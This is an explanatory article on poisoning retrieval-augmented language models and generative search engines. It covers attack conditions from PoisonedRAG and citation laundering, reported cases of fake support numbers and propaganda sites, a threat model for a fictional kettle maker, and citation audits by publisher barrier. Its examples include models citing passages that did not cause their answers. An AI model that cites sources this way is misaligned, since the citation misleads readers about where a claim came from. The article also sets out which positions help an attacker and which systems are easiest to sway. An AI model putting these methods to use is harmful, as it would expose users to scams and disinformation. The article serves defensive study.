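# Poisoned sources and citations in retrieval-augmented language models: how they get selected and how to select sources more safely

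## How a retrieval-augmented system finds, uses and cites its sources

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. It has no information about events after its training data ends, and it sometimes writes fluent but unsupported statements. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system retrieves documents relevant to the question and passes them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. A bank may run such a system over its own files. A generative search engine, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT with web search on, runs it over the open web and writes one answer with citations, whereas older search engines listed links.

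Citations are meant to let readers check an answer, but readers easily trust an answer because it has citations, without checking them. An attacker can exploit this habit with a poisoned source, a document written or altered so that the system will repeat a chosen claim. An answer that repeats the claim can look as well documented as any other.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a shopper asks a generative search engine how long the warranty lasts on the K2, a kettle made by Tarnwick. (Both are fictional.) *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general description of how such an engine answers a question, and *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) reused it with small changes. The process has four steps.

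1. A language model rewrites the user's question $q$ as several search queries $\{q_1, \dots, q_n\}$, for example one on the K2's guarantee and one on Tarnwick's general terms of sale.
2. A search engine runs the queries and returns ranked pages. The top few form the set of sources $S = \{s_1, \dots, s_m\}$.
3. A model condenses each page $s_j$ into a summary that keeps what bears on the question.
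4. A model writes the answer $r$ from the summaries. The answer is a series of sentences $l_1, \dots, l_k$, and each sentence $l_i$ has a citation set $C_i \subseteq S$, the sources that its markers point to.

The full function also takes as input what the system knows about the user, so two people who type the same question may get different answers from different pages. Mochizuki and colleagues point out that the set $C_i$ can be empty, because some sentences have no citation. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the ideal with two measures. Citation recall is high when relevant citations support every statement in the answer, and citation precision is high when every citation supports the statement it is attached to.

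Real systems differ from this scheme, but the operators of large commercial ones publish little about how. Aggarwal and colleagues modelled their four steps on BingChat as it worked at the time, but their own experimental system skipped the summaries and gave the text of the top five Google results directly to GPT-3.5. This difference probably matters for security, because if a system summarizes its sources, a planted claim has to make it into the summary.

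In a private collection, the search step usually ranks texts by their similarity to the question. One encoder, $f_Q$, turns the question $q$ into a vector, and another, $f_T$ (sometimes the same one), does this for each text $t$ in the collection. The retriever then scores each text by $\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(q), f_T(t))$, typically a dot product or a cosine, and passes the $k$ highest-scoring texts to the model, where $k$ is often five. The score does not depend on who wrote the text or whether it is true.

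### Publisher, support, cause and truth

In the dominant design, as *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) describes it, the model generates a citation marker such as "[2]" as an ordinary token, by the same process as the words around it, and software then turns the marker into a link. Some systems instead return text and source identifiers in separate fields, and others add citations in a later pass over the finished draft. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a system looks for supporting documents only after it has written the answer, the citations cannot reflect how it produced that answer. None of these designs ensures that a citation names the source the claim came from.

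Four questions about a cited claim therefore have separate answers: who published the cited page, whether the page supports the claim, whether the page caused the claim, and whether the claim is true. Say the search for the kettle's warranty returns three pages. Tarnwick's own warranty page gives two years, which is correct. A consumer magazine's review covers boiling times and noise and does not mention the warranty. A forum post, planted by a reseller with stock to clear, gives five years. The system could produce any of these answers:

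| Answer, citation and origin of the claim | Publisher of the cited page | Support? | Cause? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two years", citing Tarnwick; the model took it from that page | The manufacturer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Two years", citing Tarnwick; the model had it from training | The manufacturer | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Five years", citing the forum post; the model took it from that post | An anonymous account | Yes | Yes | No |
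| "Five years", citing the magazine; the model took it from the forum post | A known magazine | No | No | No |

A good publisher doesn't guarantee that a claim is true either. If Tarnwick had shortened its warranty last month and forgotten to update the page, the answer's claim would be false even though it cited a primary source (a page from the company the question is about) that both supported the claim and caused the system to make it.

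The two "two years" rows are hard to tell apart because the shopper sees the same text in both. Anyone can look up a page's publisher or check whether the page supports the answer, but the output doesn't show whether the page caused the answer. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. When the model produces an answer from training and then attaches a passage that fits, they call it post-rationalization. They also observe that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the cited page contains the wrong claim, as in the forum-post row.

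Even when nobody is attacking, a model can cite a passage that did not cause its answer. Wallat and colleagues found this for up to 57% of citations in an experiment on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. The model answered a question from five passages. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran it again. In one case the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and had cited an article about him. After the edit it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. The citation moved this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets,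 and for 2.9% on a set built from web pages. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers, did no better.

The two studies used different models and scoring, so the drop from 57% to about one in seven is not evidence of progress. The test shows directly that a few matching words can steer the citation marker. It is an inference from this result that the original marker was not good evidence of where the answer came from either. The direct finding is more worrying for security because attackers control the wording of their pages.

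### Closed collections and the open web

Mochizuki and colleagues distinguish systems that search a fixed, curated, closed database from systems that search the web. The operator of a closed database can list everyone with permission to add documents, review what they add, and delete any documents that turn out to be bad. The operator of a web-based system has none of these controls, because anyone can publish, pages change without notice, and another company may own the search engine that selects pages for the model. Defenders of a generative search engine have to assume that its index already contains planted pages and that more will be added.

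Researchers testing the security of closed collections have mostly asked how many bad texts an attacker must insert. Mochizuki and colleagues argue that on the web the main concern is whether the system picks up even a small amount of planted material. They grade publishers by content-injection barrier, which is how hard it is to publish chosen content under a given kind of publisher's name, because an attacker can post on a forum far more easily than place an article in a national newspaper.

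Closed collections are safer, but they can still be poisoned. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonedRAG* that an insider can plant texts in a company's private database. Many supposedly fixed collections are also copies of open sources. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, described as conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and a private copy of Wikipedia would contain those edits. The safety of a collection therefore depends on who could write to the material before it was added, regardless of where the collection is now stored.

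### What a planted page has to achieve

*PoisonedRAG* is the starting point for most later work on the subject. Its attacker picks some target questions $q_1, \dots, q_M$, picks a false answer $R_i$ for each, and adds a set of planted texts $\Gamma$ to a clean collection $D$. The aim is to make this fraction as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(q_i,\ \text{top-}k(q_i;\, D \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\big]$$

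The formula gives the attack success rate, which is the share of target questions to which the model gives the attacker's answer when it works from the $k$ texts that the retriever picks from the contaminated collection. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from the formula. The *retrieval condition* holds when the planted text is among the $k$ texts that the retriever returns. The *generation condition* holds when the model produces the false answer given the planted text alone as its context.

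Their experiments show that getting a planted text retrieved and getting the model to give the false answer are separate problems. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts, planted texts that only repeated the question filled every retrieval slot but succeeded 3% of the time. Texts that asserted the false answer, with no effort to match the question, filled about half the slots and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts written to do both succeeded 97% of the time. On a second question set, HotpotQA, the plain false assertions filled nearly every slot and succeeded on all the target questions, so an attacker does not always have to tailor a text to the question to get it retrieved.

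The 97% became the famous figure (the abstract gives a more general 90%), and it needs its conditions attached. The attacker had no access to the collection, the retriever or the answering model, which makes the result more alarming. But the attacker planted five texts for each of 100 questions, and the system fetched five texts per question, so that 96% of what the model received was poisoned. It seldom had anything true to weigh against the lie. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted texts among the five, the success rate rose with it:

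| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

The models were PaLM 2, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and others of that generation, and the questions all had one short factual answer. The result is historically important because it established that a handful of planted texts among millions can be enough to mislead a system. It gives no estimate of how often a planted page would mislead a current search engine.

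Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that *PoisonedRAG* works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer, which is hard to arrange and easier to detect. This slightly overstates the limitation, since *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text in five. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, allows only one planted text per question, and they report higher success rates than earlier attacks achieved. Defenders should therefore not assume that an attacker needs to plant many texts.

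Both conditions also apply to the web, in adapted form. Mochizuki and colleagues restate the retrieval condition as ranking high in the search results, and the generation condition as having the page's content used and reflected in the answer. An attacker who wants to spread a false claim can use the same techniques that legitimate publishers use for generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing pages so that these systems cite them more. Aggarwal and colleagues found that such rewriting raised a page's visibility in answers by up to 40%.

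Neither condition concerns the citation. Guo adds a *citation condition*, which requires the answer's citations to include the source the attacker wants named. Meeting the generation condition does not guarantee this, because the process that determines what a sentence claims is separate from the one that determines which citation marker appears. The two conditions can even conflict. Text that firmly states a falsehood is good at getting it into the answer, but the model then tends to cite whichever source it would naturally cite, which is usually not the one the attacker wants. In Guo's experiments, the citation condition was the harder one to meet.

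The citation condition matters only to attackers who also care which source is cited for the claim. The reseller with too many kettles may be content if shoppers read "five years", whichever source is cited.

### A poisoned page cited, or a trusted page blamed

In the simpler attack, the system repeats the false claim and cites the poisoned page itself. The shopper reads "five years" with a link to the forum post. The post does contain that figure, so a check that the source supports the claim passes. The only sign of a problem is the publisher, and a reader will notice it only by asking why an anonymous post should outrank the manufacturer.

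The other attack is citation laundering, in which the system takes the claim from the poisoned page and credits it to a trusted one. The shopper reads "five years" with a link to the magazine. Guo's attacker controls a single source, cannot alter the others, and leaves the correct evidence in the model's context. The cited page is on the right subject and from a respectable publisher, but it contains no evidence for the false claim. A rule that checks only who published the cited pages would miss this. Checking whether the cited page supports the claim should catch it, since the magazine never mentions a warranty, but Guo reports that such checks are insufficient on their own.

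MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, includes an entry called "Citations" (AML.T0067.000). MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, added the entry in March 2025 and last revised it in May 2026. The entry covers the manipulation of citations to make a response look trustworthy, and it lists three variants. The first is a correct citation for data that the adversary supplied, as when the system cites the forum post as its source. The second is a wrong citation, which includes laundering. The third is an invented citation, which needs no planted page and which Wallat and colleagues consider relatively easy to spot because the document does not exist. MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated" and rates others, including jailbreaks, "Realized".

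Guo's summary of the entry lists a fourth variant, authority bias, which does not appear in MITRE's text. The parent technique, AML.T0067, describes adversaries who use prompts to manipulate the trusted parts of a response. That description fits poorly with *PoisonedRAG*, which relies on false statements, and with Guo's attack, which gives the model no instructions. ATLAS covers planting content under two other entries, AML.T0066 for writing material so that user queries will retrieve it and AML.T0070 for getting it into the data that a RAG system indexes. A team that logs a laundered citation only under AML.T0067.000 therefore records the false credit but not the page that caused it.

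## Deciding which attackers and which questions to defend against

A catalogue such as ATLAS covers what attackers could do to any system. The operator of a particular system has to work out who would find it worth attacking and which questions they would target. Security engineers write this down as a threat model, which can be a short list of who might attack, what they would gain, where they can publish, which questions they would target, and how a false answer would harm the user.

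Nobody can defend against every possible attack, so it makes sense to start with those already carried out. For each reported case, the defender records who planted what, where they put it, which systems repeated or cited it, how long that took, and what anyone other than the original reporter has confirmed. Independent confirmation is often limited, because most public cases come from journalists pursuing a story or companies selling a product.

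### A ranking of hot-dog eaters

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and put himself first. The page took him 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), a summary of his BBC article. Within a day Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

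Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* provides a small outside confirmation. In it, Germain mentioned a second hoax page, about traffic police who hula-hoop. The interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for the topic while they talked, and the AI Overview gave her the names of officers he had made up.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy the trick by publishing a rival page that ranked her first, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain guesses that this happened because a BBC article and several blog posts had mentioned his claim by then, even though the BBC article described it as false. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, debunking the claim made the assistant more likely to repeat it, and a system that counts how many pages mention a claim would be measuring publicity, including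 from pages that call it false.

Germain had no competing pages to outrank. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line, so the case is a poor guide to contested subjects. But Germain says he also found commercial examples, including reviews of a medical product that drew on a fake study the company had put online. He mentions a study in which ChatGPT, asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's self-flattering ranking in about 44% of cases. He does not name the study, so the figure is only a lead to follow up.

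### False support numbers

Seven months later, the security company Vigilance Security published research on a campaign it named Dark Sourcery. Scammers had put false phone numbers, email addresses and login pages for well-known companies into forum posts, reviews, PDF files and imitation support pages. They changed what the models would find and, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) stresses, did not break into any model.

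Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that the researchers counted 374 targeted brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts with fake support numbers appear every day, some of them on government and university websites, and archived copies can still supply a number after a site deletes the post. ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews have sometimes given customers these numbers as the companies' own. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to change a flight or unlock an account, then charges far too much or asks for card details. Neither Globes nor NEWSru.co.il reports how long it takes for a posted number to appear in an AI answer.

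Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers phoned some of the numbers and heard this routine themselves, but that the number of victims is unknown. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that the figure of 374 comes from the vendor's own research, not an independent census. The figure counts brands that scammers targeted, so it describes the attack surface, which is the places where an attacker could put content that reaches an answer. It doesn't measure how often an assistant passes that content on.

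The technique is better supported than the count, because other companies found it separately. Aurascape, another security vendor, reported in December 2025 that scammers were planting airline phone numbers on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube and Yelp. According to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, when Aurascape researchers asked for Emirates' reservations number, Perplexity gave them the number of a scam call centre. Google's AI Overview gave fake numbers with booking instructions and ten sources, some of which looked like government and university pages. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found scam numbers in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support, where the scammers were targeting people who wanted to report fraud. These firms have a commercial interest in alarming findings, but their findings agree, and anyone can check them by asking for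 a number and ringing it.

Google told the Dark Sourcery researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed their report as not reproducible because answers vary from one query to the next. Answers do vary, but that is a weak reason to close the report, because a false number that appears in one answer out of twenty still reaches customers, and a defender who asks once will probably miss it. Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted also declined to act, saying that nobody had breached their own systems. An operator whose assistant relies on someone else's search index should therefore not count on the index's owner or the impersonated brand to remove poisoned sources.

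### The Pravda network and the argument over its effect

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites run from Moscow. They publish tens of thousands of articles a week, most of which repeat claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that the aim is to influence AI models more than human readers. She works for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

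NewsGuard's best-known figure is that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The test covered 15 false narratives (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower number. They wrote 13 yes-or-no questions. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda's own stories. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited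 a Pravda site, but only four cited a Pravda site to support the false claim.

Defenders can learn more from the results for each chatbot than from the averages. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, while ChatGPT and Gemini had none. Yet Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for 14 of the 21 false answers in the whole study. An audit that only searched the citations for known bad domains would have ranked the chatbots in the wrong order, because it would have found no problem with the chatbot that gave most of the false answers.

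Several things could explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, picked obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own study also has limits, most of which they acknowledge. They asked 13 questions, all in English, on a single day, 22 April 2025. That was more than six weeks after NewsGuard's report came out, so the companies had had time to react. Sadeghi says that by May some chatbots no longer cited Pravda domains but still repeated Russian false claims, now citing other propaganda sites. NewsGuard's business is also relevant, because it sells AI companies a data feed for blocking such claims.

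The newest test, from August 2026, is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared since December 2025. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the test covered six chatbots and four search engines. On average, the chatbots correctly debunked the false claim about three-quarters of the time. Summaries at the top of search results did worse but still challenged the claim in a majority of cases. The chatbots also left false claims completely unchallenged less often than traditional search results did.

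The quarter remaining after that three-quarters is not comparable with NewsGuard's 33%, because the questions, products and scoring all differ. All these tests start from questions about known falsehoods, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user's question gets a planted answer. Alyukov and colleagues ask AI companies to publish aggregated usage data for that reason. On present evidence, state propaganda gets into answers less often than the 2025 headlines suggested, and the rate depends heavily on the question and the product.

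### Copies of trusted sites

Instead of building a reputation, an attacker can imitate a publisher that already has one. In September 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit, exposed a Russia-linked operation that it called Doppelganger. The operators had registered domains that resembled those of at least 17 media organizations, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*, copied the sites' designs and filled them with pro-Kremlin articles. The copies, made before ChatGPT was released, were meant to fool human readers. The case belongs in a threat model because it shows that attackers will imitate publishers on this scale, but EU DisinfoLab's exposé contains no evidence about AI answers.

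NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, used false stories from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that had invented local newspapers such as the "Boston Times". The ten chatbots tested repeated the stories 31.75% of the time, and Sadeghi says they failed to recognize the papers as fronts.

Scammers have used the same trick on shoppers. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to cloned websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The clones took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found them, attributed the Russell & Bromley case to the lack of an official website. The retailer went into administration in January 2026 and its new owner, Next, absorbed it, but people kept searching for its site. Ask Silver also suggested that someone might have poisoned the language model itself. OpenAI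 said it had removed the sites from its search index, which suggests a simpler cause, that ChatGPT found them through search.

### Why empty topics are the easiest to capture

Several of these cases involve a data void. Microsoft researchers, quoted by Sadeghi, define this as a topic on which the available information "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A data void helps the attacker meet all three conditions.

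If a system fetches five pages for each question and twenty good pages answer it, a planted page has to outrank sixteen of them to get in. If only two good pages exist, the planted page gets in without outranking either, and it makes up a third of what the model reads on the subject. If there are no good pages, it is the only evidence. The *PoisonedRAG* attack worked best when planted texts filled every slot. In such a void, an attacker can come close to that with a single page, because the other fetched pages don't address the question. The planted page is also the natural one to cite. Citation laundering is probably harder in a void, since it needs a respectable page on the same subject that the model can cite for the planted claim.

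An attacker can create a void by inventing a topic, as Germain did, or by inventing a name. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor who did not exist. The only earlier material under that name concerned an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America. Chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated the story, although the Danish military had denied it to NewsGuard that month. Narrow details of a famous subject can also be voids. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, questions about widely debunked claims drew no Pravda citations, while questions about details found only in Pravda's stories drew 20 of the 34. Small languages are also vulnerable. Sadeghi describes tests by others in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

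Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and "grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence models, as rival explanations for Pravda's appearance in models' answers. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda would appear in answers to all sorts of questions, but it appears almost only where better sources are missing. They add that the network translates everything in bulk, which someone targeting gaps would not do. Sadeghi regards the Hansen story as a void that propagandists exploited on purpose. This disagreement matters much less for defending a system than for judging Russian strategy, because planned and unplanned successes rely on the same gap, and the next attacker can target it. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target particular voids.

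Attackers can also succeed where there is no void of reliable sources. Scammers got into answers about Emirates and Dunelm even though both have official websites. The support-number scammers seem to do this by posting the same number in so many places that the true one no longer stands out.

### Five positions an attacker can hold

What an attacker can do depends largely on where they can write. The table sorts the cases by this position and gives the condition that each position makes easier to meet. The third column is a judgement drawn from the cases, and only controlled injection experiments can quantify it.

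| Position | What it needs | Condition it makes easier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting on a platform | A free account and a way past the moderators | Retrieval: search engines already know the platform, and one person can post many times | False support numbers in forums and reviews |
| Owning a site | A domain name and an hour's writing | Generation: the owner controls every word, so the page can answer the exact question | Germain's ranking; the Pravda network |
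| Imitating a publisher | A lookalike domain and a copied design | Citation: the link appears to name a source that people trust | Doppelganger; the Russell & Bromley clones |
| Taking over an expired or hacked domain | Money for a lapsed domain, or a break-in | Retrieval and citation: the page benefits from the domain's standing, and the link names a real institution | Airline numbers on hacked university sites |
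| Contributing to a private collection | Permission to add documents, or a route by which outside text gets in | Retrieval and citation: few texts compete, and the link carries the organization's own name | The insider in *PoisonedRAG* |

All the takeovers reported here involved hacked sites. An attacker who buys an expired domain would presumably benefit from its old links and reputation in the same way, for the price of a registration and without hacking anything.

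Some attacks fall between two rows. ZeroFox, another security vendor, found false support details for a travel brand in a PDF on a University of Michigan share drive. Getting a file into a shared folder may take only an account, which is much easier than getting an article onto a university's home page, but the citation shows the same domain. The content-injection barrier therefore depends on which part of a site holds the text, and a defender who grades whole domains will rate some very easy targets as difficult.

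Attackers also plant text on several kinds of sites. Ariel Simon of Vigilance Security told the trade publication Dark Reading that the Dark Sourcery operators used university and government sites together with forums, social networks and reviews, according to IlSoftware.it. A model can treat text that one person wrote in all these places as agreement among unrelated sources.

### Priorities for a support assistant

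Tarnwick, the fictional kettle maker, runs a customer-support assistant. It searches the company's help pages and customer forum first, then the open web if they contain no answer. The security team has time to protect only a few kinds of question properly.

The expected monthly loss from one kind of question is $n \cdot p \cdot c$, where $n$ is how often customers ask it, $p$ is the chance that an answer contains a planted claim, and $c$ is the average cost of such an answer. The team doesn't know $p$ before it has run any tests, but it can estimate the other two. The figures here are invented:

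| Question | $n$ per month | $c$ | $n \cdot c$ | Likely attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support number or refund page | 2,000 | $300 | $600,000 | Phone scammers |
| Safety of a damaged or discontinued kettle | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 | None known |
| Length of the warranty | 5,000 | $20 | $100,000 | A reseller |
| Descaling and cleaning | 10,000 | $2 | $20,000 | A seller of descaler |

Contact questions come first unless planted claims are six times as likely in warranty answers as in contact answers, or thirty times as likely in descaling answers. The cases suggest that planted claims are more likely in contact answers, since criminals already plant fake support numbers at scale and can make money from every call. Contact questions are also the easiest to protect, because Tarnwick knows its own phone number and the assistant doesn't need to look for it on the web.

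The safety questions rank second, although they have no obvious attacker, because a discontinued kettle may have no current page, and the assistant would then have to rely on whatever a stranger has written. Tarnwick can fix most of this by publishing the missing pages, which it should do anyway. The reseller with the "five years" post ranks third because he has a real motive, but the harm would be moderate and a manufacturer's page contradicts his claim.

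The team then goes through the attacker positions. The easiest way in is the company's own customer forum. Because the assistant indexes it as company material, anyone with a free forum account can write to the private collection, and a false number posted there would appear under Tarnwick's name. The web search is the other weak point. It runs only when the company's pages have no answer, so it runs mostly on data voids. The first things to test are therefore a false number in the forum and a false number on an outside page, followed by a cloned support site. Employees who can edit the help pages could do more damage than outsiders, but there are few of them and the company knows who they are, so requiring a second person to approve changes to contact and payment details guards against the worst of that damage.

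Tarnwick lists state propaganda among the attackers it has decided not to defend against, because a kettle company's assistant can decline questions about Ukraine. For an assistant that summarizes the news, the order of priority would be nearly the reverse. The document should also record what would reopen the decision, such as a false number in the forum or a plan to retire a brand or domain. Customers will keep searching for a retired name, as they did for Russell & Bromley, and someone else can put up the page they find.

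## Measuring which publishers a system cites

Tarnwick's security team has chosen its questions but still doesn't know how likely a planted claim is to reach the answers. It can narrow this down before planting anything by asking the assistant ordinary questions and recording whose pages it cites. Outsiders have more opportunity to plant a claim if many citations go to forums, where anyone with a free account can post, than if nearly all go to pages that only the company can edit.

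Mochizuki and colleagues developed a procedure for this kind of audit and applied it in September 2025 to questions about political parties in Japan and the United States. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) describes a second round from May 2026 with new questions. The same four people wrote both papers.

Mochizuki and colleagues grade each cited publisher by its content-injection barrier, which they now define only as how hard it is to publish there. An earlier version of their 2025 paper defined it as the difficulty of manipulating an answer by placing malicious content. The current definition is more accurate because an audit of citations doesn't test any attack.

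### From questions to percentages

The procedure has six steps. The figures here are from the 2025 round.

1. Fix the questions. The team wrote 20 templates, half on policy and half on ideology. One asks whether a party currently puts debt restraint or growth-oriented investment first. Filling in the names of nine Japanese and five American parties gave 280 questions, in Japanese for Japan and in English for the U.S.
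2. Put each question to each system several times, because a system may cite different pages from one run to the next. Five runs on three systems produced 4,200 answers, all on 4 September 2025.
3. Identify the primary sources. The auditor lists the domains that each party officially runs, and every citation to one of them counts as primary.
4. Sort the other publishers into categories: party, media, platform, owned (a site whose owner can publish at will), academia, government and non-media industry. Two language models with web search each receive the page's full address and its WHOIS record, which says who registered the domain. If the two labels agree, the label stands. If they differ, a person looks into the publisher and decides.
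5. Map the categories to barriers. Platforms and owned sites are low-barrier. Media and company sites are medium-barrier, because they have an editorial process, although the publisher may have a bias or an interest. Academic and government sites are high-barrier. Sites of rival parties form a separate group, called opponent sources.
6. Compute each group's share of all citations, $P_\lambda = |C^\lambda| / |C|$, where $C$ is the set of citations and $C^\lambda$ is the part of it that belongs to group $\lambda$.

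For the 2026 round, the team took its topics from the Manifesto Project, an established academic classification of party programmes, and had language models write 33 broader templates. One asks for a party's current position on economic regulation and free markets. The team collected one answer for each combination of template, party (five American and eight Japanese), system (three) and invented user profile (three), for a total of 3,861 answers.

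### Ten citations from an invented answer

Suppose a generative search engine answers a question about the K2 kettle's warranty with ten citations to seven pages. Here, the "opponents" are rival manufacturers.

| Cited page | Citations | Labels from the two models | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick's warranty page | 3 | Not needed | Primary |
| A thread in Tarnwick's customer forum | 1 | Not needed | Primary |
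| A rival manufacturer's comparison page | 1 | Rival; rival | Opponent |
| A consumer magazine's review | 2 | Media; media | Medium |
| A small shop's product page | 1 | Non-media industry; owned | Medium, after a person checked |
| The reseller's post on a public forum | 1 | Platform; platform | Low |
| A government page on consumer rights | 1 | Government; government | High |

The shares are 40% primary, 30% medium, and 10% each for opponent, low and high.

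Step 3 counts the customer forum as primary because it is on Tarnwick's domain, but anyone can post there, so it belongs in the low-barrier group. Moving that one citation lowers the primary share to 30% and doubles the low-barrier share to 20%. A company that audits its own assistant should therefore list the parts of its site that only staff can edit, instead of the whole domain. The rule also wrongly counts an organization's official social network account as low-barrier because it is on a platform, although only the organization can post from it.

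Mochizuki and Noguchi acknowledge that their categories are coarse. They group all academic sites together, whether or not anyone reviewed the page, so a scam PDF on a university share drive, like the one ZeroFox found, would count as high-barrier. It is also unclear how they classified Reddit. In 2025 the team described it as a typical low-barrier source, but the instructions to the classifying models listed it as an example of media, which is medium-barrier. If the models followed those instructions, the published low-barrier shares are too low.

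The classifiers are themselves language models with web search, so they may also label a cloned site "media" if it is convincing enough to get cited. The registration record offers some protection, because copying a site's design doesn't change who registered the domain. However, many owners hide their names behind a privacy service.

The share of citations that go to low-barrier pages can make a system look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one planted page in an answer. If one citation in eight is low-barrier, about three in four answers with ten citations contain at least one low-barrier page, compared with about two in five answers with four citations. These figures are rough because they treat citations as independent, which they are not. The number of citations matters when comparing systems because it varies widely. For the two main American parties in 2025, Gemini averaged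 about eleven citations per answer, Claude about nine and GPT-5 about four. An auditor should therefore also report the share of answers that cite at least one low-barrier page, which neither paper's text does.

### Results by system and country

The table gives the share of citations that went to the party's own sites and the share that went to low-barrier sites.

| Round | System | Own sites, U.S. | Own sites, Japan | Low-barrier, U.S. | Low-barrier, Japan |
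|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 43.9% | 63.0% | at most 7.9% | 7.2% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.0% | 60.9% | 30.9% | 19.9% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.1% | 60.9% | at most 39.6% | at most 19.8% |
| 2026 | GPT-5 | 67.2% | 83.1% | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | under 20% | not stated | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 53.7% | at most 12.9% | at most 9.2% |

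The 0.1% limit for GPT-5 comes directly from the paper, and the other limits follow from its figures. In 2025, for example, 43.9% of GPT-5's American citations went to party sites, 24.3% to high-barrier sites and 23.9% to medium-barrier sites. That leaves 7.9% for low-barrier sites and rival parties together.

The systems cite different kinds of publishers. In 2026 GPT-5 cited almost nothing that a member of the public could have posted. Gemini had the largest share of citations to low-barrier publishers in both countries and also cited rival parties most, at 12.4% in the U.S. Claude relied on medium-barrier publishers, mostly news and company sites, for 59.3% of its American citations and 37.1% of its Japanese ones. An attacker who wanted to influence Claude's answers about American parties would do best to get a claim into a news outlet or onto a company's website, while a forum account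 might be enough to influence Gemini's.

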